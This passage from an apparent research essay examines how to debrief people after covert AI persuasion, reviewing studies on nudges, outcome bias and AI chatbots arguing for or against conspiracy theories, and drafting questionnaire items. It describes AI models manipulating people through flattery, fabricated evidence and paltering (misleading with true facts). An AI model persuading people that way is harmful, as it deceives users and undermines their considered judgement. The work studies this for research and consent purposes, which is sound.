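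But people who imagine an influence may judge it differently from people who have experienced it. In *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021) had 1,322 people either choose or imagine choosing whether to fill in a longer questionnaire for no extra pay. People who imagined facing a default and read an explanation of it expected less autonomy than people who imagined no default (3.69 against 3.90). People who actually faced the default reported no loss of autonomy, with or without the explanation. However, this experiment is weakened by the fact that the default did not significantly change what people chose. In an earlier experiment it did, raising the share who chose the long version from 45% to 61%, and people again reported no loss of autonomy, though they had received no explanation.

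This complicates the proposed check for self-produced approval, in which people who never talked to the AI judge a description of its tactics. If those people judge flattery more harshly than Ruth does, the AI may have changed her standards, or they may be harsher only because they are imagining the flattery rather than experiencing it. A fairer comparison group would talk to an AI that flattered them but said nothing about whether flattery is acceptable.

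Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, came closer to the two questions for Ruth, because the same people made a choice and then judged the method. In one of their seven experiments, 817 people imagined a landlord offering them energy-saving upgrades. He told some of them before they chose, and others afterwards, how the default was meant to influence them. People chose about the same number of upgrades either way (8.27 and 8.48), but those who learned about the influence afterwards rated the landlord's conduct as less ethical (4.42 out of 7, against 4.98) and were less willing to deal with him again (3.95 against 4.71).

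So people judged the method differently depending on when they learned about the influence, but the timing did not change how many upgrades they chose. An explanation given after the choice could not have affected it, and Steffel and colleagues did not let people revise their choices. The experiment therefore does not show whether those who judged the landlord more harshly would have kept the upgrades.

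Michaelsen likewise reports that people thought worse of whoever had set a default when they learned about it only after choosing. He and his colleagues studied the question further in *Downstream consequences of disclosing defaults*, with 2,177 people whose choices had real consequences. Because a debrief about covert influence always comes afterwards, experiments that disclose the method beforehand probably overestimate how many people would approve of it at a debrief.

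### When the aim or the outcome colours the method

Researchers can also keep the method the same and change its purpose or result. If people judged only the method, their ratings would not change.

*On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions* (Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers, 2017) reports experiments in which people's judgments of a method shifted considerably with the policy used to illustrate it. The researchers described five nudges to 462 American adults and paired each nudge at random with a liberal or a conservative example. One nudge was telling people how others behave in the same situation. Some participants read that it could increase the uptake of tax breaks for people on high incomes, and others read that it could do the same for food assistance for people on low incomes. The researchers asked everyone to put the example aside and rate the nudge in general, including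 how ethical, coercive and manipulative it was.

The example affected how people judged the method. Very liberal participants rated the same nudges more favourably with liberal examples, by 0.62 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a rating from the average). Very conservative participants favoured the conservative examples by 0.26. A second experiment described automatic enrolment in pension plans and changed only whether the Bush or the Obama administration had enforced it, with similar results. Expertise didn't seem to prevent the bias. Among 107 senior state and local officials, the estimated bias was 0.73 for the very liberal and 0.85 for the very conservative. Estimates for 48 city mayors were higher still, but that sample was too small to support firm conclusions.

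When Tannenbaum and colleagues removed the political examples and sponsors, people's political views no longer predicted their ratings, which suggests they had no partisan objection to the methods themselves. Researchers can describe flattery to a stranger without saying what it was used for, but Ruth can't judge it that way because she already knows what it was used for and which belief she ended up with.

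She may also judge the method by its result, a tendency called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a physician decides that a man of 55 should have a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

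Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Those seven showed the bias anyway, as did all four students who said they had not taken outcomes into account. In a later experiment, even an outcome that never happened affected people's ratings. A man takes a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300, then learns what the gamble would have paid. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. In the same way, Ruth might forgive the flattery because she thinks she would otherwise have made an expensive mistake.

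Judging a decision by its outcome isn't always an error. Baron and Hershey point out that if we don't know what a decision-maker knew, a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision. After a vague debrief, Ruth could reasonably take her new belief holding up as a sign that the AI had argued fairly. She has much less justification for relying on the outcome after a full debrief, because she then knows what the AI did.

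Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people and found a larger effect. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. Each participant saw only one outcome, whereas the students in 1988 saw both and often remembered their earlier rating. This difference makes the two results hard to compare, but Ruth is like the 2023 participants because she sees only how her own conversation turned out.

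Most of these participants also thought that outcomes *should* count, with average answers above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Someone with that view is not simply making a mistake when she rates a method higher because it ended well, but her rating still partly reflects the result, so it counts as spillover here. Even among the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count, the success group rated the decision higher (1.71 against 0.96).

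Spillover on this scale would distort Ruth's answers but not make them the same. The effects in the replication are equivalent to correlations of about 0.48 when the physician decided and 0.36 when the patient did. In the nudge experiments, people's ratings of a nudge correlated at about 0.29 with their attitudes to its aim or sponsor. If people formed one impression and reported it twice, the correlations should be much closer to 1, even with some careless answers. Even when the patient died, people on average rated the decision to operate as correct.

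Spillover usually pulls a person's two answers together, so it should make differing answers look rarer than they are. If Ruth keeps the belief but condemns the flattery, she does so despite a tendency to forgive methods that produce good results.

### What AI studies have measured so far

No published study of AI persuasion appears to have debriefed people and then asked them both whether they stand by the new belief and whether they accept the method. The closest studies are by Salvi and colleagues, who measured a choice after the debrief, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues, who measured attitudes after telling people the autocomplete was biased. Researchers could adapt the separate scales in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* to ask both questions.

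They cannot fill the gap by combining results from different groups of people. Suppose one study finds that a share $k$ of people keep their new belief after a debrief, and another finds that a share $c$ condemn the method. Even if both groups are typical, the share who do both could lie anywhere in this range:

$$\max(0,\;k+c-1)\;\le\;\text{kept but condemned}\;\le\;\min(k,\;c)$$

If 60% of people keep the belief and 70% condemn the method, the *kept but condemned* group could be anywhere from 30% to 60% of people. If the other 40% drop the belief and the other 30% approve of the method, the *approved but dropped* group could be anywhere from 0% to 30%. The psychiatric and default studies make it plausible that both groups exist after conversations with AI, but researchers need both answers from each person to measure how large the groups are.

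## What it means to approve of the method but give up the belief

Ruth might have no complaint about how the AI argued and still decide that an adviser isn't worth the money. Her approval is easy to misuse, although this combination, *approved but dropped*, looks like the harmless one of the two dissociations because she resents nothing and has given up the belief the AI led her to. A firm could truthfully report that most people approve of how its AI persuades them, even if nearly all of them had since given up the beliefs it persuaded them of.

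How much weight a person's approval of the method deserves depends on why they gave up the belief. They may have learned something new, or enjoyed the discussion without ever being firmly convinced. They may also approve of a method that the AI did not use.

### Learning something new

Suppose the AI had argued openly and honestly. It told Ruth, truthfully, that local advisers charge 0.5% of a client's savings a year, and she moved from 40 to 70. A week later she learns that they have all raised their fees to 2%, and she goes back to 40. The fee rise gives her no reason to object to how the AI changed her mind. She can say she was right to change it, meaning that 70 was a sensible response to what she knew, though she no longer thinks 70 is right. Similarly, a doctor can stop prescribing a drug when trials show it to be useless and still defend having prescribed it before.

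A debrief can also supply the new facts, as it did in four experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. The researchers asked 3,996 American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed the theory with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. The first three experiments, with 2,724 people, used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first, the model had almost no safeguards and was allowed to invent evidence. Belief started at about 55, then rose by 13.6 points when the AI promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it.

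Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and had a second conversation in which a new instance of GPT-4o rebutted the first one's false claims. Their belief, which had risen by 13.6 points, fell by 19.2 and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. These figures are off by 0.2 points. Costello and colleagues adjusted the rise for people's starting beliefs but took the other two figures from direct comparisons of the same people's ratings.

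The debrief seems to have done more than cancel the first conversation, because belief ended below its starting level. The debrief was also a conversation with an AI, which argued against the theory. One participant in the second experiment began at 49 on the theory that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour, reached 99 after the first conversation and finished at 10. An AI had influenced that participant to change their mind twice, and researchers could ask whether the participant endorsed the second change as well as the first.

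People may have dropped the theories because they learned that the evidence was false, or because they stopped trusting anything an AI had told them. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave the corrective conversation to both groups. It reversed the effect of promoting a theory but preserved the effect of arguing against one. General distrust should have weakened both effects, so this result favours the first explanation. It isn't conclusive, because correcting errors about a mostly false theory would tend to push both groups away from it.

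*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) separates the AI's aim from its evidence more cleanly. In this study, an AI argued against conspiracy theories that people already believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard version and by 9.1 points when people were told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, with no detectable difference between the two. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. This suggests that more people will drop a belief after a debrief that discredits the AI's evidence than after one that only reveals its aim. However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. The 28% reduction that DiGiuseppe and Robison found with their partisan warning would be about 3 points here and could easily have gone undetected.

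### Praise that came before the disclosure

In the first of the four experiments on promoting and opposing theories, people also rated the AI. They rated it more highly when it had promoted the theory:

| Rating after the first conversation | AI promoted the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of its arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| New information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
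| Adversarial (−2) to collaborative (2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Unbiased (−2) to biased (2) | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Rise in trust in AI (1 to 7 scale) | 0.52 | 0.37 |

All these differences except the one for bias were statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people had picked theories they found partly credible, so the AI arguing for the theory affirmed their judgement and the AI arguing against it challenged it. In one sentence about all four experiments pooled, they write that people rated the AI more highly when it argued *against* the theory. That contradicts the separate results and the paper's own discussion, and may be a slip.

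These ratings and the final beliefs don't establish that people approved of the AI's method and gave up the belief. People rated the AI before they learned that it might have lied to them, and afterwards the researchers measured only belief again. Someone who rated the arguments highly could have been furious once she learned this. The ratings also didn't measure whether people found the method acceptable, since a person can find an argument strong and still think that nobody should have used it on her. The experiments therefore show how *approved but dropped* could arise, when a correction follows an agreeable conversation, but not that it did.

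If the researchers had asked about the method after the debrief and some people had still approved, there would be two awkward explanations. The corrective conversation addressed the AI's false claims but not the extra trust the AI had gained, so the approval might have outlasted the belief, which would make it self-produced approval. Or people might have excused the AI because the correction had undone the damage. Their approval would then be a form of outcome bias and would come more from the debrief than from anything the AI did.

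### Enjoying the argument without being convinced

Ruth might also give up the belief without learning anything new. After a lively conversation, she leaned towards the side she had just heard and answered 70. By the end of the debrief the effect has worn off and she is back near 40, though she still thinks the AI argued well.

The conspiracy experiments offer some evidence that an AI can move people's ratings without firmly convincing them. In the first experiment, only 7% of the people who heard the AI promote a theory moved 40 points or more towards it, while 16% of those who heard it argue against a theory moved that far away from it. The people who heard a theory promoted finished at about 69 on average, nearer to "uncertain" than to "definitely true".

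In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues had people write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and say how likely they would be to share it. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each raised belief by 16 to 23 points, while the other model, GPT-5.2, mostly declined to promote the theories. With the three models that raised belief, the share of people willing to post in a theory's favour rose by only 4 to 9 percentage points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. When the AIs argued against the theories, that share fell by 24 points. People may have reported more belief than they were prepared to commit to. They may also have been convinced but worried about how they would look, so reluctance to post is only weak evidence of a shallow belief.

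Some changes in belief that AI produces last. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a conversation averaging 8.4 minutes reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 16.8 points more than one about a neutral topic. Belief had not significantly recovered after ten days or two months. There is no matching figure for theories that an AI promotes, because the researchers corrected those beliefs before people left the study.

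Someone whose belief the AI never changed has no new belief to give up, so she doesn't belong among the people who approved of the method but gave up the belief. Measuring belief only before the conversation and after the debrief wouldn't separate the two groups, because someone who went from 40 to 70 and back to 40 would have the same two scores as someone who stayed at 40.

It would still be useful to know whether people praise conversations that don't change their minds. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on their own analysis of transcripts from the 2024 study. They describe some unconvinced participants as lackluster and others as angry, and quote several who thought the chatbot naive. They don't describe anyone who praised the conversation but remained unconvinced, though they were studying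 resistance and so had less reason to look for such people.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues asked people whose belief had not fallen why they found the AI unpersuasive. Of the 474 whose answers they analysed, 11.2%, or about 53 people, said something good about the AI, usually with a reservation. The true share could be lower, because a language model classified the answers and made most of its mistakes in small groups like this one. Some of the 53 also said that the AI had persuaded them, or that they had made an error with the slider. The true share could also be higher, because a question about why the AI failed gives people little reason to praise it.

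### Approving of something the AI did not do

Some people in the same study said they already agreed with the AI, although it had argued against their view. If one of them called its method acceptable, she would be approving of an AI that had supported her view, which this one had not done.

A clear debrief should correct a mistake as large as that. It is less likely to correct the impression that an AI which says only true things cannot mislead. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. They then had another AI system check its claims:

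| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when promoting a theory | Change in belief when promoting | Change in belief when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, accurate claims only | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The instruction made the AI much worse at promoting conspiracy theories and hardly affected its ability to argue against them. But the average of 4.6 points hides two very different kinds of conversation. In 14.8% of them, the AI did not promote the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. If $x$ is the average rise in the other 85.2%, then

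$$0.852x-0.148\times 14.4=4.6$$

which gives an $x$ of about 8. So when the AI did make the case for a theory using mostly true statements, it still moved people by about 8 points, and roughly nine in ten of the theories were false. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5.1 points in this experiment and by more than 10 in each of the first two.

Costello and colleagues use the term paltering for using true statements to create a false impression. An AI can do this by choosing suggestive facts, leaving out context or putting two facts side by side so that they seem connected. Costello and colleagues distinguish the *local* truth of each claim from the *global* truth of the conclusion the claims support, and an argument can reach a false conclusion even when every claim in it is true.

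Ruth's AI could have done the same. Suppose it truthfully told her that people with financial advisers have far larger savings than people without them, but left out that people with large savings are more likely to hire advisers. At the debrief, the researchers tell her that the AI was trying to raise her rating and that everything it said was accurate. Ruth says she has no complaint, because it only used facts. Then a friend points out who hires advisers, and she changes her rating back to 40.

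She was right that the AI used only facts, but wrong to infer that it had not misled her. She approved of being informed, but the AI had selected information for the impression it would leave. She might still approve after a full explanation, on the grounds that any advocate picks the facts that suit their case and listeners should expect it. She would then be approving of what the AI did. If she instead withdraws her approval, then she had approved only of being informed and never of the method the AI used.

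The debrief in these experiments was not designed to bring this out, because it dealt with false claims. In the third experiment, the AI averaged fewer than one false claim per conversation when it promoted a theory. Participants also had to confirm that they had probably heard false claims, so someone who had heard none might condemn the AI for lying when she should have objected to what it left out. To judge paltering, people need to know which facts the AI omitted and how those facts would have changed their overall impression.

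### The change, the conversation or the rule

When Ruth approves of the method but gives up the belief, she could be endorsing the change in her belief, the conversation, or a general rule about acceptable persuasion.

Ruth endorses the change only in the case where fees went up, and only as reasonable at the time. In the other cases she doesn't think she was right to move to 70, or doesn't think she ever really did. She can approve of the conversation without approving of the change that was part of it, just as someone can think that a trial was fair and that the jury got it wrong. The loser of a fair trial may still have a duty to accept the verdict, because courts have to settle disputes. Ruth has no similar duty to accept the conclusion of a fair conversation once she has found a good reason to reject it.

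Someone can enjoy a conversation with an AI without approving of how it changed her mind. She might say that the 15-minute discussion was interesting and polite, but still disapprove of the method and not want the AI to use it on her mother.

If someone who has given up the belief would accept the same tactics when an AI used them on other people, or in support of a view she rejects, she is applying a rule. Her rule might be that an AI may argue as hard as it likes if it tells the truth and lets people answer back. This seems the best reading of her approval if she has thought about it. She can't be excusing the method because she likes the belief it gave her, so in one respect her approval is more informative than that of someone who kept the belief. Her approval is also easier to get wrong, because even with a sensible rule she will reach the wrong answer if she has misunderstood what the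 AI did. She makes this mistake when she approves of paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, as "only using facts". Even when she applies the rule correctly, she can't use it to judge whether an adviser is worth the money.

The lenient and strict views agree about this cell, though they disagree about *kept but condemned*, because both require Ruth to stand by the belief and she doesn't. A sceptic agrees that her approval of the method doesn't prove endorsement, but would also question whether her rejection of the belief is her own considered view, since a persuasive debrief may have produced it.

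Only someone who thinks approving of the method is enough would count this as endorsement. Their best case is the rise in fees, where Ruth approves of the conversation and still defends having changed her mind, but she has since reversed that change. A researcher who recorded her as endorsing it would attribute to her a view of advisers that she gave up when she learned what they now charge.

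## Writing questionnaire items for the belief and for the method

To place Ruth in one of the four combinations, researchers need to know whether she still holds the new belief, whether she stands by it and whether she accepts what the AI did. The six items below are an untested draft covering all three questions. She answers them after the debrief, and the researchers already have the ratings she gave before and after the conversation.

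| | Item | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | "A financial adviser is worth the money for someone on an average income." (the original claim, word for word) | 0 (no agreement) to 100 (complete agreement) |
| B2 | "Knowing how the conversation worked, I stand by my present view." | 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), or "I have no settled view" |
| B3 | "What are your reasons for your present view? Please leave out anything for which you have only the AI's word." | Open |
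| M1 | "The way the AI went about changing my mind was acceptable to me." | As for B2 |
| M2 | "Had I known beforehand, I would have agreed to it." | As for B2 |
| M3 | "The same method would be acceptable for a view I reject." | As for B2 |

### Replacing "Are you glad the AI changed your mind?"

A single question about whether people are glad can't separate their view of the belief from their view of the method, and they may be glad about something else. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. He debriefed them and later sent them a questionnaire. The Open University reports that 84% said they were glad to have been in the experiment and 1.3% said they were very sorry. *New Insight on a Famous Study*, in The American Scholar, includes some of their comments. One volunteer was delighted to have taken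 part and hoped to have been of some use. Another wrote, "I did not like the idea of giving the shocks."

We therefore can't tell from the 84% how many volunteers accepted the deception. Someone could be glad to have helped science and still think Milgram should not have lied. Ruth, too, could be glad because she enjoyed the conversation, or because the study paid well.

Gladness also overlaps with gratitude, which people may not feel even when things turned out well for them. *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* objects to the "thank you" theory on the grounds that people may believe an ordeal made them stronger or wiser without being grateful to whoever forced them through it.

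The rewrite has three parts. It starts with "Did the conversation change your view?", so that respondents don't have to accept that it did. B2 then covers the belief, and M1 covers the method. Researchers who also want to measure gladness can add "I am glad I took part in the conversation", as long as they score it separately from B2 and M1.

Campwala, Guyette and colleagues (2020), in *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*, asked separately whether people were glad of the result and whether they agreed with the method. They interviewed 93 patients and relatives about a trial that gave blood plasma to badly injured patients on the way to hospital. The patients could not consent, so the researchers had enrolled them without asking. Of the 93, 90.3% were glad of the enrolment, 88.2% agreed with enrolling them or their relative without consent, and 81.7% agreed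 with enrolling patients without consent for the trial in general. These figures are close, but a survey with only the first question would have overstated support for enrolling patients without consent in general by almost nine points.

### The belief items

B1 has to use exactly the same wording as the earlier ratings. If the researchers changed "worth the money" to "usually worth the money" and Ruth went from 70 to 62, they could not tell whether her belief had changed or she was responding to the new wording. They also should not show her the earlier ratings until she has given the new one, since she might copy the last number.

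Ruth's answer to B2 means little without her answer to B1. If she goes back to 40 on B1 after the debrief and strongly agrees on B2 that she stands by her present view, she is endorsing her old belief and has dropped the new one. If she answers 67 and strongly agrees, she has kept the new belief and endorses it. If she answers 67 and disagrees, she still holds the new belief but does not stand by it. Averaging B1 and B2 into one belief score would be a mistake, because a high B2 score can go with either a high or a low B1 score.

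The opening words of B2, "Knowing how the conversation worked", make it a question about her view after the debrief. Without them, she might answer as she would have an hour earlier. But they also remind her of the flattery just before she judges her belief, which could cause spillover. In a pilot, researchers could drop these words for half the participants. If people who condemn the method stand by their beliefs much less often when they see the full wording, the words may be causing their disapproval of the method to affect their answers about the belief, or may be reminding them of something they have good reason to consider. The answers to B3 should help show which.

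B3 is included because saying that one stands by a belief takes little effort. The request is to leave out only the reasons that rest on the AI's word, not every reason that came from the AI. Ruth got from the AI the argument that an adviser can stop a client from selling in a bad month, but she can judge it for herself. She can't do that with an invented survey about retirement savings, because her only evidence for it is that the AI mentioned it. If she were asked to leave out everything the AI said, she would have to drop the good argument along with the survey.

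Coders can then count a reason as independent if it cites the person's own experience, a source she has checked or an argument she could defend without mentioning the AI. They should not see the method answers, because a coder who knows that Ruth was furious about the flattery may be more willing to believe that she thought hard about advisers. B3 comes last in its block because defending a view can strengthen a person's attachment to it, and she should answer B2 before that happens.

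### The method items

M1 is the direct question. The words "went about" focus Ruth on what the AI did rather than on the belief she ended up with, and "to me" makes the question about her own standards. Without "to me", she might instead report what she thinks the rules allow.

M2 stands in for the consent that covert influence makes impossible. Answers to M1 and M2 can differ. Ruth might find the flattery acceptable but say that she would have declined because she dislikes being studied, or she might disapprove of it but say that she would have agreed out of curiosity. She could also take "it" in M2 to mean the whole conversation, so a longer version would be clearer: "Had I known beforehand that the AI would flatter me, I would have agreed to let it do so." The item is about permission, so it doesn't matter that knowing about the flattery might have stopped it from working.

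People are not very good at reporting what they would have agreed to, but they may find it easier to imagine a specific action than abstract consent. The plasma trial offered wristbands to anyone who wanted to opt out in advance. None of the 93 people interviewed had known about them, and 8.6% said they would have opted out. A similar item for Ruth would be "If there had been a box to tick for a conversation without compliments, I would have ticked it." However, not ticking the box wouldn't necessarily mean agreeing to the compliments, because some people would leave it empty only because they can't be bothered.

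M3 is the questionnaire's main protection against spillover. If Ruth gives the method 6 out of 7 on M1 and 2 on M3, she may be excusing the flattery because it led her to a view she likes. If she gives it 6 on both, she seems to be applying a rule about persuasion. Researchers can record the difference between M1 and M3 for each person.

Campwala and colleagues provide evidence that this is worth checking. After their first round of questions, they told people that plasma had improved survival and asked some of the questions again. Then they asked people to imagine that it had made no difference or done harm, and asked once more.

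| People who agreed with enrolment without consent | Before hearing any result | After the good result | After an imagined neutral or bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| For themselves or their relative | 88.2% | 94.6% | 79.6% |
| For the trial in general | 81.7% | 84.9% | 72.0% |

The method was the same throughout, and nobody could have known the result at enrolment. But everyone heard the good result before imagining the bad one, so some of the drop may be a reaction to the contrast. Asking the same person three times also encourages her to give a different answer each time.

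People can sincerely think that a method's purpose matters, so a gap between M1 and M3 isn't always spillover. *The acceptability of delayed consent for prehospital emergency care research*, a South African survey, found that 69% agreed that researchers could enrol patients without permission if the study would directly benefit the patient, but only about 45% agreed if it could benefit only other people in future. That difference looks like a considered view about when the method is justified. Ruth could similarly think flattery is fine for getting someone to see a doctor but wrong for selling a service, so researchers who find a large gap in her answers should ask her why.

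M3 has two weaknesses. First, "a view I reject" may bring to mind something repugnant, such as a defence of racism, and Ruth would then be rejecting that view and not the method. Adding "about money" would help. Second, if she has dropped the belief, she now rejects the view the AI argued for, so M3 is almost the same question as M1. The wording "The same method would be acceptable if the AI had argued for the opposite side" works for everyone, because people who kept the belief consider a view they reject and people who dropped it consider a view they hold. This wording is less vivid, but it is better when researchers expect many people to drop their new beliefs.

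None of the three items covers what the AI may do to other people. Researchers who want to evaluate an AI system as well as one conversation could add "It would be acceptable for the AI to use this method on other people." Campwala and colleagues found less support for the general practice than for people's own enrolment. However, the South African survey used general and personal versions of the same conditions and found differences of only a few points.

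### Approval or no objection

People can call a method "acceptable" without approving of it. Someone who thinks flattery is harmless but slightly silly will probably agree with M1, and so will someone who thinks the AI behaved perfectly. The first person would probably not agree if M1 instead read "I approve of the way the AI went about changing my mind", and neither would agree if it read "I object to the way the AI went about changing my mind".

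Whether an item measures approval or lack of objection can change the headline result. Suppose that, of 100 people, 25 think well of the method, 40 don't mind it and 35 object. A researcher who asks whether people approve will report 25%, and one who counts everyone who doesn't object will report 65%. *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting*, a review of studies that enrolled emergency patients first and asked for consent later, found that acceptance of the practice ranged from 50% to 95.6% even among studies with favourable results. The review suggests that the framing of the question may explain the range, though the studies also differed in other ways.

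M1 measures lack of objection because that is the more natural standard for an influence that is already over. Most people have never formed a positive opinion of how a conversation partner should argue, and it would be odd to treat the lack of one as a complaint. Researchers who need the stricter standard of approval can also ask everyone who agrees with M1, "Did you think this was a good way to go about it, or did you just not mind?" They will have both figures, so they don't have to decide in advance which one matters.

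The middle of the scale is also ambiguous. A 4 out of 7 could mean that Ruth has thought about the flattery and finds it neither good nor bad, or that she hasn't made up her mind. Quante distinguishes these as neutral and suspended judgements, and the separate answer "I have no settled view" keeps them apart. Campwala and colleagues labelled the midpoint of their scale "no opinion" and reported it as neutral, so readers can't tell the two groups apart in their figures.

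The same option matters for the belief. The psychiatric patients who rated their need for hospital chose among six answers from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", with no midpoint. Gardner and colleagues grouped these into yes and no. Answers clustered at the two ends, so the grouping probably lost little information. But an answer for undecided people might have shown whether some patients who said no at admission had private doubts. If Ruth has no settled view of advisers after the debrief, she has neither endorsed the new belief nor gone back to the old one, and researchers shouldn't push her into either group. B1 has no such option because it must stay identical to the earlier ratings.

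### What existing scales keep apart

Researchers in other fields have written items that separate a result from how it came about, but none of their scales fits Ruth's case without changes.

Gardner and colleagues used the **MacArthur admission interview** with their psychiatric patients. One question was about need: "Do you believe that you need to be in a hospital?" Four others measured coercion, including "How free did you feel to do what you wanted?" Another four measured fairness, including how seriously people took what the patient said and how much chance the patient had to speak. Yes-or-no questions covered whether anyone had tried to persuade, bribe, threaten or force the patient.

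The yes-or-no questions are the most useful to copy because they separate what happened from what the patient thought of it. Researchers should check that Ruth knows what the method was before she judges it, since otherwise her answer will be about a method the AI did not use. Akbulut and colleagues ended their manipulation experiments with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. A short quiz before M1 would show whether Ruth has understood that the compliments were deliberate.

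The fairness questions would be a poor choice for AI. A flattering chatbot takes everything Ruth says seriously and lets her talk for as long as she wants. She could honestly give it the highest rating on both points, partly because of the flattery.

In their experiments on default nudges, Michaelsen and his colleagues used six items for autonomy, one for satisfaction with the choice and four for threat to freedom, meaning whether the format seemed meant to influence participants. In the last experiment, they also asked whether people objected to the format, because the threat scale alone would have counted people who noticed an attempt at influence but didn't mind it as objecting.

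Ruth's satisfaction is with the belief, while her objection is to the method. The autonomy items don't belong with either, because covert influence works partly by leaving people with the impression that they are in control. A high autonomy score could mean that the AI respected Ruth or that it hid its tactics well.

**Regret scales in medicine.** The closest model comes from the Netherlands. Van Tol-Geerdink, Leer and colleagues (2015), in *Does a decision aid for prostate cancer affect different aspects of decisional regret*, followed 240 men who were choosing between surgery and radiotherapy. They wrote separate scales for three kinds of regret:

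| Scale | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Process regret | 7 | "I regret the way the decision was reached" |
| Option regret | 7 | "I regret the choice that was made" |
| Outcome regret | 4 | "I regret the side effects I experienced" |

Six months after treatment, the men rated their regret about side effects at 3.0 out of 5 on average, but their regret about the choice at only 1.5. Someone can dislike what a treatment did to him and still think he chose well, and a single question about regret would have hidden this difference.

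Van Tol-Geerdink and colleagues also asked about process regret before treatment began, so the outcome could not influence the answers. Researchers can't do this with Ruth, because by the time she learns about the flattery, it has already helped to produce her new belief. M3 partly makes up for being unable to ask her earlier.

Only one of the seven items in their process scale mentions regret about how the decision came about. Most of the others concern information, such as "I know the pros and cons of the treatment". A man who felt well informed would score low on process regret even if his doctor had bullied him. Ruth could likewise feel well informed about advisers' fees and be angry about the compliments, so every item in the method block should be a judgement of what the AI did.

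### Who answers what, and in which order

Some people will not have changed their minds, so they have no new belief to endorse. Researchers can identify them by comparing the two ratings they gave before the debrief, ignoring the one they gave after it.

Researchers need a rule for how large a shift counts as a change, since few people pick exactly the same point on a slider twice. They can base the rule on a control group. Suppose people who discuss cooking with an AI also rate the claim about advisers twice, and 90% of them give a second rating within 6 points of their first. The researchers could then count only shifts of more than 6 points as changes, provided they set that rule before they look at the main results.

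| Ratings before and after the conversation | Belief block | Method block |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the AI's side, such as 40 to 70 | All items | All items as written |
| Hardly moved, such as 40 to 43 | B1 only | "trying to change my mind" in M1 |
| Moved away from the AI's side, such as 40 to 25 | All items, analysed separately | "trying to change my mind" in M1 |

People whose beliefs hardly changed fit none of the four combinations, but their answers about the method are still a useful comparison for those of people whose beliefs did change, because they have no new belief to make them lenient towards the AI. The comparison is imperfect, since some of them may have kept their old belief because they noticed the flattery and disliked it.

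A different group may answer no to the first question of the rewrite, "Did the conversation change your view?", even though their ratings moved. Ruth may have moved by 30 points and say no because she thinks she worked it out for herself or because she doesn't remember her first answer. Researchers should show her both ratings between B1 and B2. If she still says that the AI had nothing to do with it, she can answer B2 about her present view, but they shouldn't count her as endorsing a change that she denies. She should also get the version of M1 with "trying to change", which assumes only that the AI tried.

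The order of the blocks matters because answering one can change the answers to the other. A question can even create the feeling it is supposed to measure. *Unexpected outcomes of measuring decision regret* (2022) describes a study of decisions about breast cancer surgery in which asking about regret caused a patient to feel it. If Ruth answers the method block first, anger about the flattery may lead her to mark down the belief. If she answers the belief block first, she has just written a defence of financial advisers and may be inclined to forgive the AI that got her interested in them.

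Randomizing the order for each person lets researchers measure these effects but doesn't remove them. Suppose 30% of people keep the belief and condemn the method when the belief block comes first, and 20% do so when the method block comes first. The average of 25% describes neither group, so the researchers should report both figures. They can get a cleaner estimate of how many people condemn the method by using only those who answered the method block first. This doesn't work for combinations of belief and method answers, because each person has to answer both blocks. If the gap is large, moving B3 to the end would show whether writing out reasons causes it.

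Randomising the order of the two blocks can't reveal the effect of anything that comes before both, because every participant sees it. Milgram sent volunteers a report with his questionnaire that explained the deception and why he thought it had been necessary. An article from the British Psychological Society treats their answers as after-the-fact justifications coloured by the debrief. A debrief that defends the flattery as essential to important research would similarly give Ruth a reason to accept the flattery just before she answers M1. Participants should learn why the researchers used deception, but that explanation can follow the last item.

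### One factor or two

Factor analysis is the standard way to check whether people's answers to different items all reflect one general impression. It tests whether a few unobserved quantities, called factors, can explain the correlations among the answers.

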